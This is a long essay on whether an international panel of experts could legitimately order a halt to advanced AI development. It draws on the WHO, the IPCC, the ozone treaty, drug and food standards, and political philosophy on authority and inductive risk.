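# Expert authority and public trust: the WHO, the IPCC and the power to halt AI

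## What are the WHO, the IPCC and a body that could halt AI?

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are the best-known international bodies through which experts inform governments about dangers that cross borders. The WHO is the United Nations' health agency and, among other things, warns of epidemics. The IPCC reviews the science of climate change. Neither can order a state to stop an activity. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would create a more powerful body, a panel of technical experts that could make states and companies stop developing the most advanced systems. No such body exists. Its supporters would have to show that unelected experts had the right to give such an order, and get governments and publics to accept it. The WHO and the IPCC have dealt with milder forms of both problems for decades.

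### The World Health Organization

States created the WHO by treaty. Their delegates signed its constitution in New York in 1946, and it took effect on 7 April 1948. Its highest body is the World Health Assembly, in which each member state has one vote. A smaller Executive Board nominates the Director-General, and the Assembly makes the appointment. The current Director-General is Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former health minister of Ethiopia. The Director-General hires the staff and picks most of the outside scientists who sit on the WHO's advisory committees. Governments therefore choose the Director-General, who chooses most of the experts, and voters directly elect none of them.

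The WHO is funded by annual dues from its members, called assessed contributions, and by voluntary contributions, which donors often tie to programmes of their own choosing. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, dues follow a scale that the United Nations calculates mainly from each country's GDP and the Assembly approves every two years. In the 1970s dues supplied about three-quarters of the WHO's revenue, but governments froze them in real terms in the early 1980s, and by 2020–21 they covered only 16% of the programme budget, according to the WHO (2025). Member states agreed in 2022 to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. In May 2025 they approved a second consecutive rise, of 20%, and a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, down from the $5.3 billion originally planned.

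The WHO's dependence on a few large donors turned out to be a weakness. In January 2025 President Trump gave a year's notice that the United States would leave. The United States had accepted full payment of its dues as a condition of leaving when it joined in 1948, but the notice had expired by February 2026 with about $260 million still unpaid, The Straits Times' *WHO chief says turmoil following US exit creates chance for reset* reported. Argentina has also given notice. The United States had supplied nearly a fifth of the WHO's budget and 34% of its money for health emergencies in 2024–25, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*, and the WHO expected its workforce to shrink from 9,401 to 7,360 in under eighteen months.

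The WHO's largest funder is now the Gates Foundation, a private charity. China now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary gifts were still low in 2025, as The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) noted. Tedros told his Executive Board that he wanted a WHO "that's no longer a contractor to the biggest donors". He was asking for higher dues at the time, so he had a reason to overstate the problem, but the funding figures support his description.

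### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member states and does no research of its own. Its authors read the published literature and report what it establishes, using a fixed vocabulary for how certain each finding is. The IPCC (2024) describes the results as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that its authors may set out what different policies would do but do not tell governments which to adopt. The founding brief was slightly wider. According to the IPCC's own history, the UN General Assembly asked in December 1988 for a review "and recommendations" on the state of knowledge about the climate, its social and economic effects and possible responses.

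The IPCC's member governments elect a Bureau of scientists to guide its work. The Bureau members in charge of each report choose its authors from people nominated by governments and observer organisations or known through their publications. For the sixth round of reports, they chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, according to the IPCC's fact sheet on author selection (2024). The authors are unpaid. At the end, government delegates approve each report's summary for policymakers (SPM), a short text stating its main findings, line by line with the authors present. The IPCC considers this endorsement one source of a report's authority.

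The IPCC has far less money than the WHO. Its 2027 budget is about 10 million Swiss francs, or $11.7 million, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. The WHO spent roughly 290 times as much on its programmes in 2025, about $3.4 billion, according to Swissinfo. All of the IPCC's money comes from voluntary contributions. In 2025 it received 3.8 million francs and spent 6.9 million, according to preliminary figures it gave its members (IPCC, 2026). If contributions stayed at that level and spending followed the plan, the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the current round of reports was complete. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes part of the shortfall to the loss of American money.

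Governments also control the calendar, and since 2024 they have been unable to agree on it. They disagree about whether all three main reports of the current round should appear before the end of 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement finish their second "global stocktake", a formal review of the world's progress on climate change. Many European, African and Pacific states want the reports out in time. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those pushing hardest to hold back the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions until after the stocktake. Supporters of delay argue that some developing countries need longer to work through the science. In October 2026 a meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timeline, and it also failed to settle the budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Delegates met again online and agreed a 2027 budget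 on 4 December, but they put off the calendar talks until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's group on physical science, called the official announcement of that deal "misleading", because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

Johan Christensen, who studies public administration at Leiden University, describes two rival accounts of how much power experts have in international government. In one, elected leaders have handed decisions to insulated specialists, and citizens have lost their say. In the other, politicians pick the advisers, write their terms of reference, quote the advice that suits them and ignore the rest. Christensen thinks neither account is wholly right, and he complains that hardly anyone has tested them beyond single cases.

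Governments can withhold the IPCC's funding or delay its work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of rule by experts. But they would hardly spend more than two years fighting over when the IPCC publishes its reports if those reports made no difference to the negotiations that follow.

### Assessing, warning and commanding

Much of the confusion about expert bodies comes from conflating three legally different powers: assessing evidence, raising an alarm and giving a command. When a storm comes, a weather service assesses evidence by publishing wind and rainfall records, and raises an alarm by issuing a warning and advising people to stay off the roads. A mayor who orders everyone to leave the houses along the shore is giving a command, and may well know less meteorology than anyone at the weather service.

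The IPCC has the power to assess evidence and publish findings, but a government that ignores those findings breaks no rule. Care matters more than timing in this work, so its authors can take years and can report where the evidence is thin.

Raising an alarm is harder, because somebody has to decide on a particular day that the evidence is good enough. An alarm that comes too early costs money and makes the next one less believable, but more people may die if it comes too late. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty-like rules by which states report outbreaks, the WHO's Director-General may raise the formal alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and he attaches recommendations to it. States have legal duties under the IHR, such as reporting outbreaks, but they took on those duties themselves, through the Assembly, and no committee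 of experts can add to them.

A body that could halt AI would have the power to command, which means making decisions that states are legally obliged to carry out. The WHO and the IPCC lack this power. States can still break the law, so a command to stop something also needs inspectors and penalties to enforce it.

| Body | What it can do | What it issues | What a state must do in response |
|---|---|---|---|
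| IPCC | Assess evidence | Findings, with a degree of certainty | Nothing |
| WHO | Raise an alarm and recommend | An emergency declaration with advice | Nothing that the advice alone requires |
| Halt body (does not exist) | Command | A binding order to stop or cut back | Obey, and make companies on its territory obey |

The table ranks legal power, not influence. Governments may disregard an order they despise, even if it is legally binding, but a warning can empty airports within a week if they believe it.

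### Authority, legitimacy and trust

Suppose a surgeon is certain that a patient's appendix is about to burst. She has *epistemic authority*, which is standing to be believed on a question because one knows more about it. A patient who dismisses her diagnosis is being unwise. But if he is an adult of sound mind and refuses the operation, she may not operate, even if she is right. She lacks *practical authority*, which is standing to decide for others, so that they have a duty to comply. If he consented, she would have his permission to operate, but he could still withdraw it before she began.

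Practical authority does exist in medicine, but it comes from the law that created an office rather than from the expertise of the person who holds it. In many countries a public health officer can order a person with infectious tuberculosis into isolation. The order holds even if the patient is a lung specialist who knows far more about tuberculosis than the officer does.

If that law is good and the officer keeps within it, most people would say the order has *legitimacy*, meaning that the officer has the right to make this decision for others, whether or not they accept it. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief, among governments or the public, that a body has that right. People can wrongly believe or wrongly doubt that someone has it. For example, patients will follow an impostor's instructions if he wears a white coat, and crowds have resisted lawful quarantines.

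*Trust*, by contrast, is the willingness to rely on a body's statements or actions without checking them, as most people do when they take a prescribed pill. The man with the bad appendix may trust his surgeon completely and still refuse the operation, perhaps because his religion forbids a blood transfusion he might need.

Evidence about one of these things is therefore poor evidence about another. A poll in which most people trust the WHO's advice on vaccines does not show that they would let the WHO close a factory. A government can accept the IPCC's account of the atmosphere without accepting that the IPCC may set its energy policy. Surveys add a further difficulty because they measure trust in different ways. Some measure whether people have confidence in an organisation, and others measure whether people think it did its job well. A body that wanted to stop an industry would need people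 to believe its finding and accept its right to act on it, and people could easily believe the finding without accepting that right.

### What an AI halt would involve

An *AI halt* is an enforced stop to, or deep cut in, the training or running of advanced AI systems. Somebody would have to define which systems it covered, find the data centres used to train and run them, verify that the machines had stopped, and penalise anyone who carried on. Somebody would also have to set the *halt threshold*, the level of estimated risk at which a halt is judged worthwhile. People who want experts to make the decision argue that few politicians can understand the technical evidence, and that governments racing one another have strong reasons to wait too long. Their proposals differ on whether the experts would order a halt themselves or only advise those who do.

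The WHO and the IPCC cannot give orders, but a body with the power to halt AI could. It might therefore face a worse version of their troubles. If states will hold up a budget over the timing of a non-binding report, they will presumably fight harder over who may shut down an industry in which they have invested heavily. But greater power could also bring more trust, at least if the body used it well. A body that may only advise is blamed for disasters it had no power to prevent, and some of the distrust it meets may come from that weakness. Which possibility is nearer the truth depends on what the WHO and the IPCC did with the powers they had, and on how governments and publics responded.

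## Does knowing more give experts a right to decide?

The simplest argument for letting experts halt AI is that they would make the best decision, but that isn't enough on its own, because a surgeon who knows more than her patient still needs his consent. Yet people often have a duty to obey someone who knows more than they do. A passenger in a burning aircraft, for example, ought to do what the flight attendant says without first being asked for consent. Philosophers disagree about why the surgeon needs consent and the flight attendant doesn't, and much of their recent debate starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*.

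### Authority as a service

Raz thought that authorities exist to serve the people they give orders to, a view he called the service conception. Its central test is the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Under this test, a traffic official normally has authority over a driver if the driver would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to him by treating her orders as binding than by working out for himself what to do.

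A driver has reasons to get home alive and to avoid killing anyone, whether or not a traffic code exists. Raz held that orders should rest on reasons like these, which people already have. An official who told him to wash her car would be serving her own purposes, so her order would carry no authority.

Raz also gave "binding" an exact meaning. A binding order is a *pre-emptive* reason, meaning it replaces some of the driver's own reasons instead of being added to them. If a friend recommends the coast road, the driver weighs that advice against everything else he knows. If the official closes the coast road, the driver is supposed to stop weighing. This can make sense, though it sounds servile, when the official's judgment is better than his. If she is right nine times out of ten and he is right six, obeying her only when he agrees amounts to following his own judgment, and he will be right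 six times out of ten instead of nine.

Raz added two limits. First, getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. This would rule out a ministry that chose people's spouses, even if it chose well. Second, the person who is to obey must be able to know that the authority knows better, so on Raz's account a genius whose judgment nobody can check has no authority.

This argument, which does not depend on elections, could support expert rule over AI. Governments and companies already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe. If a panel could judge more accurately than a minister or a chief executive when a system had become too dangerous, governments and companies would follow those reasons better by treating its orders as binding. The race between governments adds to the case, since each might prefer that all of them stop rather than all keep racing, but still refuse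 to stop alone. A common order could get them to stop together, much as a traffic code gets drivers onto the same side of the road.

The test could give the panel authority over some governments but not others. A state with excellent AI scientists of its own might do just as well by its own judgment, while a state with none would gain a great deal from obeying. The panel could then lack authority over the very states where the data centres probably are. The need to co-ordinate partly solves this problem, since even a well-informed state cannot end a race by itself.

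Raz's requirement that people be able to tell who knows better is harder to meet. A weather service earns trust because anyone can check its forecasts against the next day's weather. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because the kind that a halt is meant to prevent has never happened.

Critics have also complained that political authority presupposes a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and that Raz left it out. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considered whether consent could create such a bond, or whether it might consist in membership of a community. Either bond would be weak between the public and a global panel that most people had never heard of.

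### Estlund's objection

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. He answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. Denying that experts exist would be an easier way to resist expert rule. But *Authority and Expertise* points out that if nobody knew more than anyone else about what governments should do, it would be hard to explain how voters criticise politicians or choose among candidates.

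His best example is religion. If one religion were true and had implications for what the law should be, and if knowledge gave authority, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubted that they knew anything special. Hardly anyone accepts that. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" does not improve the reasoning. Caplan answered that a majority bosses people about just as much as a panel of economists with the power to review laws would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and said that some bosses are legitimate. He objected only to the idea that knowing best makes them legitimate.

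Estlund requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. People who think their race should rule other races are disqualified, so their objections don't count. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund says that even if the pope has a direct line to God, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

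An AI panel would have difficulty meeting this requirement. A sensible person could accept that its members were superb engineers but doubt that they knew when an industry should stop. Estlund gave one reason for such doubts in his exchange with Caplan, which is that educated people may share some trait that distorts their moral judgment. Researchers now know to control for race, class, gender and religion, but there may be other such traits that nobody has thought of. Some AI experts may be biased because they own shares in the companies concerned, and others because they have built a career on warning about them. Estlund doesn't claim that suspicions like these are correct, because his objection requires only that a reasonable person could have them.

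Mulligan, who defends *epistocracy*, or rule by those with relevant knowledge, replies that Estlund's requirement would equally rule out democracy, since reasonable people can object to any way of allocating power. Estlund can answer that one person, one vote doesn't require anybody to accept that someone else is wiser. This is only a partial answer, because reasonable people may object to majority rule on other grounds. Mulligan also rightly asks for a better definition of a "reasonable" objection, since Estlund leaves open which views are disqualified, and that determines how much the requirement rules out.

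Jason Brennan, another defender of epistocracy, focuses on the incompetence of voters rather than the wisdom of experts. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than giving everyone the vote. One can reject his view of voters and still apply part of his argument to AI. If nobody may halt AI, the companies that build it and the governments that host them still decide whether to continue. They impose a risk on people in every other country, who have not accepted that arrangement either.

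Estlund's theory supports unelected bodies more than his slogan suggests. His model of legitimate power is the jury. Nobody elects jurors, but their verdict binds even when it is wrong, and a jailer may not release a convict he privately believes is innocent. The verdict is binding because trials tend to reach the right answer, and this tendency is recognisable from all qualified points of view. A coin toss would be equally fair to both sides, but nobody would be obliged to obey it. Estlund calls this view *epistemic proceduralism*. He also thinks the jury system binds people who never agreed to it, because refusing to agree would have been wrong.

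Supporters of a halt body could use this argument to say that a state would act wrongly if it refused to join a well-designed one, and is therefore bound as if it had joined. But they would first have to show, in a way that people who disagree about AI could all recognise, that the body's procedure tends to get things right. Courts hear thousands of cases, and appeals reveal some of their mistakes, but a halt body might make only one large decision in a decade. If it ordered a halt and no catastrophe followed, supporters would say the halt had worked, critics would say there had never been any danger, and it would be very hard to prove either side wrong.

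### Why good advice is not an order

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz with an example about retirement savings. Darwall has good reasons to save, and a financial expert knows much better than he does how to go about it. Suppose he would do best by treating her instructions as binding rather than as advice. The case then seems to meet Raz's test, yet she has no right to order him to do anything. If he spends the money on a boat, he acts foolishly, but he doesn't disobey anyone. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, concludes that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind". Someone who would benefit from obeying an expert has a reason to do what she says, but that doesn't give her a right to his obedience.

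In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) argues that practical authority is the standing to make demands and hold people responsible, and that nobody gets this standing from being right. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can give him a reason to move in two ways. She can get him to see that she is in pain, which is a reason for anyone who can help, or she can demand that he get off. The demand makes sense only if she has the standing to make it and he is answerable to her if he ignores it. Similarly, logic requires people not to contradict themselves, but this doesn't give a stranger on a train the standing to demand that they stop.

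Darwall accepts authority based on rank, such as a sergeant's authority to order a private to do ten press-ups. But the order is only a threat unless the sergeant can justify her authority to the private, as one responsible person to another, in terms he could reasonably be expected to accept.

Raz agreed that the financial expert has no authority, but he denied that she passes his test. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose and he believes her, he knows what she knows about that choice, and he gains nothing more by obeying. McBride, who reconstructs this reply, thinks it assumes that an authority must know something the other person still does not know after the instruction. Raz said that expertise matters to practical authority only when it is combined with something else, such as a need for co-ordination. Traffic law involves that need, because until someone makes a rule, there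 is no correct side of the road for the driver to learn.

This reply works for a man who believes his adviser and acts on that belief. It works less well for a man who believes her but knows he will panic and sell when the market falls. Since belief alone won't stop him from selling, he would do better to treat her instructions as binding, but he still owes her no obedience. So Darwall's example still holds with this slight change. His own theory has a weakness too, because it relies on what people could *reasonably* be expected to accept, and "reasonably" is no easier for him to define than it is for Estlund.

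For a body that could halt AI, the exchange between Raz and Darwall is more useful than either man's theory. Suppose a panel publishes its finding and evidence, and governments believe it. They now know what the panel knows, so its expertise gives them no further reason to take orders from it. But they could still race to build AI because each distrusts the others. Only a common rule would stop them, so the need for co-ordination provides most of the argument for binding power. It is a much weaker argument for giving that power to scientists, because governments acting together could issue the same order after reading the same report.

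In an emergency, people can be justified in using force without having authority. A bystander who drags a stranger out of the path of a train, for example, needn't claim any authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for such cases by distinguishing being justified in issuing and enforcing directives from having the power to impose duties on people. A government that cut the power to one runaway AI system for an afternoon might be in the bystander's position. But a long halt would require companies to declare their machines and admit inspectors for months, and somebody would have to explain why the companies had a duty to do so.

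### Where expertise runs out

Fabienne Peter, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, tries to keep what is right in both Raz and Darwall. In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019), she accepts that expertise alone is never enough for authority. But she thinks expertise can be a source of authority, which Darwall denies.

Peter argues that people can deserve blame for what they believe as well as for what they do, for instance when they ignore readily available evidence. Darwall seems to suppose that people can hold themselves to account only for what they do. Some true beliefs are about how one ought to act. So a person can be accountable for an action because of a truth about what he should do, and experts may know that truth.

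Peter still has to explain why the financial adviser can't give orders, and she borrows an idea from another philosopher, David Enoch. A driver always has a reason to stop if somebody steps onto a crossing, and a pedestrian activates that reason by stepping out. Peter thinks that a legitimate order also activates a reason people already have. A traffic rule, for example, activates their standing reason to co-ordinate on the roads. The adviser's instructions don't activate any reason, because people have no standing reason to do whatever she tells them.

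It follows that experts can have authority if they really know what should be done and their order activates such a reason. Peter restricts this claim heavily. Political decisions, including her examples of climate policy and abortion, depend on facts and values that are hard to establish, so experts tend to soon reach the limits of what they know. Where people *validly contest* what the experts claim, she says, expertise can no longer justify an order.

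Authority can still come from people's accountability to one another. Two neighbours in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and stick to the ruling, even if neither thinks it shows who was right. States could do the same. But Peter argues that a government loses legitimacy if it disregards available expertise or claims expert backing it doesn't have.

Peter's condition depends on what counts as a valid dispute. For decades tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and cancer. If any dispute counted, an industry could destroy its regulators' authority by hiring a few dissenters. But someone would need expertise to judge which disputes are well founded, if only those counted. Peter leaves the exact boundary between expertise and accountability to later work, so her condition identifies clear cases better than it settles close ones. The chance of an AI catastrophe looks like a clear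 case of valid dispute, since leading AI researchers disagree about it widely.

But her condition may give different answers for different parts of a halt body's work. Whether a data centre has exceeded an agreed limit on computing power is a technical question that inspectors with the right instruments could answer to most people's satisfaction. Where the limit should be set is much more open to dispute. On Peter's view, a panel might have expert authority over the first question but need the agreement of states on the second.

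### How much evidence is enough?

AI researchers could agree about the danger and still not know when to stop. An economist writing for Econlib (2016) made a similar point about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines Americans may buy. He argued that the FDA may know a lot about whether a drug is safe and effective, but each patient is the expert on how he would trade one risk against another. A reader, Thomas Hutcheson, replied that he knew almost nothing about the risks of millions of drugs and was happy to leave much of the choice to the FDA.

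Hutcheson is right that people hand over decisions like this, often wisely. But he was consenting only for himself, and he could not consent for a patient who would rather take the chance. With medicines, a regulator can at least compromise by allowing a risky drug and letting patients refuse it. Nobody can privately opt out of an AI catastrophe or a worldwide halt, so somebody has to choose one trade-off for everyone.

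Philosophers of science call this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific claim beyond all doubt, so scientists must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want much stronger evidence before passing the drug. Laboratory results can't determine how much stronger, because that depends on how much worse it is to poison people than to sell them bad buckles, which is a value judgement.

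Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied a few years later that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The IPCC does something like this when it attaches a degree of certainty to each finding. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% is accepting a claim about the evidence, and must still decide when she has checked that claim well enough.

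Jeffrey's method makes the value judgement smaller and easier to see. But it works only for a body that reports probabilities and leaves the decision to others. A panel that can order a halt has to pick a probability at which it will act.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A little algebra shows what goes into that choice. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if AI development carries on, and *L* the loss if it happens. Let *r* be the share of the risk that a halt would remove, and *C* what the halt would cost. On average, the halt prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth its cost if

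*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

and dividing both sides by *rL* gives the halt threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose that a halt would do 2 units of harm (*C*) and remove half the risk of a catastrophe that would do 100 (*L*). Any units work as long as *C* and *L* are in the same ones. The threshold is then 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If a second panel thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad, its *L* is 200 and its threshold is 2%.

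Both panels can draw the same conclusion from the same evidence and still give opposite orders. Suppose they agree that the chance of catastrophe is 3%, and that a halt would prevent half the average loss but cause a loss of 2. One panel puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100. It lets development continue, because a halt would prevent an average loss of only 1.5. The other panel puts the loss at 200 and orders the halt, because that would prevent an average loss of 3.

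This is another example of inductive risk. If the panel with the 4% threshold halts AI when no catastrophe was coming, it wastes 2. If it fails to halt AI when a catastrophe was coming, it gives up an average benefit of 48, which is half of 100, minus the 2 that halting would have used up. It therefore treats a missed catastrophe as 24 times worse than a false alarm, while the other panel treats it as 49 times worse.

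Small changes in the other terms matter just as much:

| Cost of halt (*C*) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Loss (*L*) | Halt threshold | Decision if *p* is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 4% | Continue |
| 2 | 0.5 | 200 | 2% | Halt |
| 2 | 0.25 | 200 | 4% | Continue |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2% | Halt |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.04% | Halt |

Scientists can say something about *p*, because whether a catastrophe will happen is a question of fact. But *p* is hard to estimate. Unlike insurers, who can count house fires, scientists have no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on, so any figure depends heavily on models and personal judgment.

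The share of risk removed, *r*, is also a factual matter, and engineers could estimate how many hidden data centres inspectors would miss. But *r* also depends on whether states obey. If resistance meant that a panel's orders removed a quarter of the risk instead of half, its threshold would double. A body that few governments accept therefore needs a higher estimate of the danger to justify the same order, even if it considers only results.

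The harm a halt would cause, *C*, is only partly a matter for science. Economists can estimate lost income, with wide margins of error, but they can't settle how to compare it with a medicine that arrives five years late, or how much it matters if the loss falls mainly on poor countries that never had an AI industry.

The largest disagreement is likely to be over *L*. Researchers may be able to estimate how many people would die in a particular disaster, but they can't measure whether human extinction is bad only for the people who die or also because later generations would never be born. Somebody who counts all those future lives might put *L* at 10,000 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold to 0.04%. Almost any serious doubt about AI would then justify a halt.

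Science also cannot show that averages are the right way to decide. Without making any arithmetical mistake, some people would accept a worse average outcome to avoid a loss that can never be undone, and others would refuse to impose a definite sacrifice on people today to prevent something that will probably not happen.

This strengthens Estlund's and Peter's objections. Experts who agreed on *p* would have a strong claim to be believed about it, but there is no comparable expertise about *L* that every reasonable person has to recognise. It also weakens Raz's defence of expert rule, because a country that hopes for cheap AI doctors and one that already has plenty of human doctors have different reasons, and a single order may serve one better than the other.

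One obvious remedy is for governments to agree on a threshold in advance and leave the panel only to estimate *p*. The people making the value judgement would then have to answer for it. But an honest panel would report a range. If the threshold is 4% and the panel thinks the chance is between 2% and 6%, governments must also specify whether to act on the middle or the top of the range. Otherwise the panel will have to decide whether it would rather risk acting needlessly or failing to act when it should.

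## Where do experts already shape decisions that bind states?

In the closest international cases, on ozone, drugs and food, experts report their findings and governments then vote. Experts rarely make binding decisions themselves. The best-established exception is the independent central bank.

### The ozone treaty

The nearest precedent for a worldwide halt is the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, used to put out fires. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet proved its cause.

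Because the science was unsettled, the negotiators included a way to change the limits without a new treaty. At least every four years, governments must review the limits using reports from panels of experts, and may then *adjust* them. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Six months after the official notice goes out, the new limit normally binds every party, including those that voted against it. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government that objects can avoid the new limit only by leaving the treaty, which takes a year's notice.

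DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it astonishing that scholars have written so little about this procedure. International bodies that make environmental rules usually either let states opt out or wait for each state to ratify. Adjustments allow no opt-out and need no ratification, and governments used them for some of their deepest cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, but adjustments required them to stop by 1996. For halons, governments replaced a freeze with a ban that began in 1994.

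Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding another chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The experts on the technology and economics panel have no vote. Governments nominate and appoint them, but they may not take instructions from anyone, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. They write their reports by consensus, include minority views and do not recommend policy.

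Governments sometimes struggle to agree even when they have expert advice. In 1997 they adjusted the treaty to require developed countries to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. The United States asked to keep about 10,000 tonnes. Two expert bodies assessed each country's requests, but governments deadlocked in November 2003 and had to hold a special meeting the following March, where they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes.

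An American environmental group then sued the US government, arguing that its rules were looser than the parties had agreed. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that American courts could not enforce the parties' decisions on exemptions. The judges reasoned that if those decisions were law, Congress might have unconstitutionally given lawmaking power to an international body. Adjustments had a stronger legal basis, because Congress had expressly included them when it wrote the treaty into American law. An order to halt AI would raise the same constitutional question in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

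The ozone negotiators also had advantages that a body with the power to halt AI would lack. DeSombre writes that American manufacturers expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Some also hoped to sell substitutes. Developed countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' agreed extra costs. An AI company that had to stop training advanced systems might have no substitute to sell, and nobody has worked out what it would cost to compensate every country that expected to benefit from those systems.

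### Drug schedules

The WHO has a formal role in international drug control. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty, governments sort drugs into lists called schedules, which determine the controls states must apply to each drug (UNODC, *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances*, 2020). A WHO expert committee reviews a drug's medical uses and dangers, and the WHO makes a recommendation. The 53 governments on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote to accept or reject it, but they may not substitute a schedule of their own.

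A simple majority of those voting can bind every party to the treaty, though most parties have no seat on the commission. A government that dislikes the result may ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it but has no right to opt out.

A second treaty, signed in 1971, covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines. It makes the WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters" but lets the commission also weigh economic, social and legal factors. This division resembles Fabienne Peter's distinction between questions that experts can settle and those that people validly contest. The treaty also gives governments more protection. The commission needs a two-thirds majority to make a decision, and a state in exceptional circumstances may refuse some of the new controls, though it must still apply a minimum set.

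Cannabis strained the 1961 system. The WHO made six recommendations, including removing the drug from Schedule IV, the strictest list, where it had been alongside heroin for 59 years. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs approved that change in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, according to the roll call in its *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020). MJBizDaily's *United Nations approves WHO recommendation to reschedule cannabis in historic vote* reported that the commission rejected the other five. Russia had organised a bloc against any change, including 15 of the commission's members, according to the Transnational Institute's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy*. The institute campaigns for looser drug laws, but if its count is right, more than a quarter of the voters had agreed on a position before the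 vote.

States have also ignored their obligations. The 1961 treaty limits cannabis to medical and scientific purposes, yet Uruguay and Canada have legalised it for recreational use. The board that monitors the treaty protested, but neither country suffered a serious penalty. Bolivia, which objected to the treaty's ban on chewing coca leaf, followed the rules more carefully. It left the treaty in 2012 and rejoined a year later with an exception for the practice.

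### Food standards

Experts can also influence states through standards that are not binding in themselves. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the WHO runs jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sets such international standards for food. A joint committee of scientists assesses the risk from an additive or a drug residue, and member governments decide whether to adopt a limit.

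In July 2012 the member states of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, voted on ractopamine, a drug that farmers feed to pigs and cattle to make the meat leaner. Scientists advising the commission had concluded that people could safely consume up to one microgram a day for each kilogram of body weight. The United States wanted a standard that would allow small residues in meat. The European Union and China, which both banned the drug, opposed the standard. It passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

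Part of this disagreement was about how much evidence is enough. The European Food Safety Authority had objected in 2009 that a study of six healthy volunteers was too weak a basis for a safe limit. Both sides could accept the study's results and still disagree about whether to eat the meat.

The vote mattered because, under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country that follows a Codex standard is presumed to be acting lawfully. A country may set a stricter rule, but it must be able to justify that rule scientifically if an exporter complains. Codex had adopted a similarly disputed standard on growth hormones in beef in 1995, by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada later won a WTO case against Europe's ban on such beef. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to put punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a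 year, but Europe kept its ban.

### Central banks

In all three of these systems, governments make the final decision. Central banks are different because the experts who study the economy also make the decision. At the Bank of England, a committee of nine, mostly economists, sets the interest rate by majority vote. The members are unelected, and their decisions affect the cost of almost every mortgage in the country.

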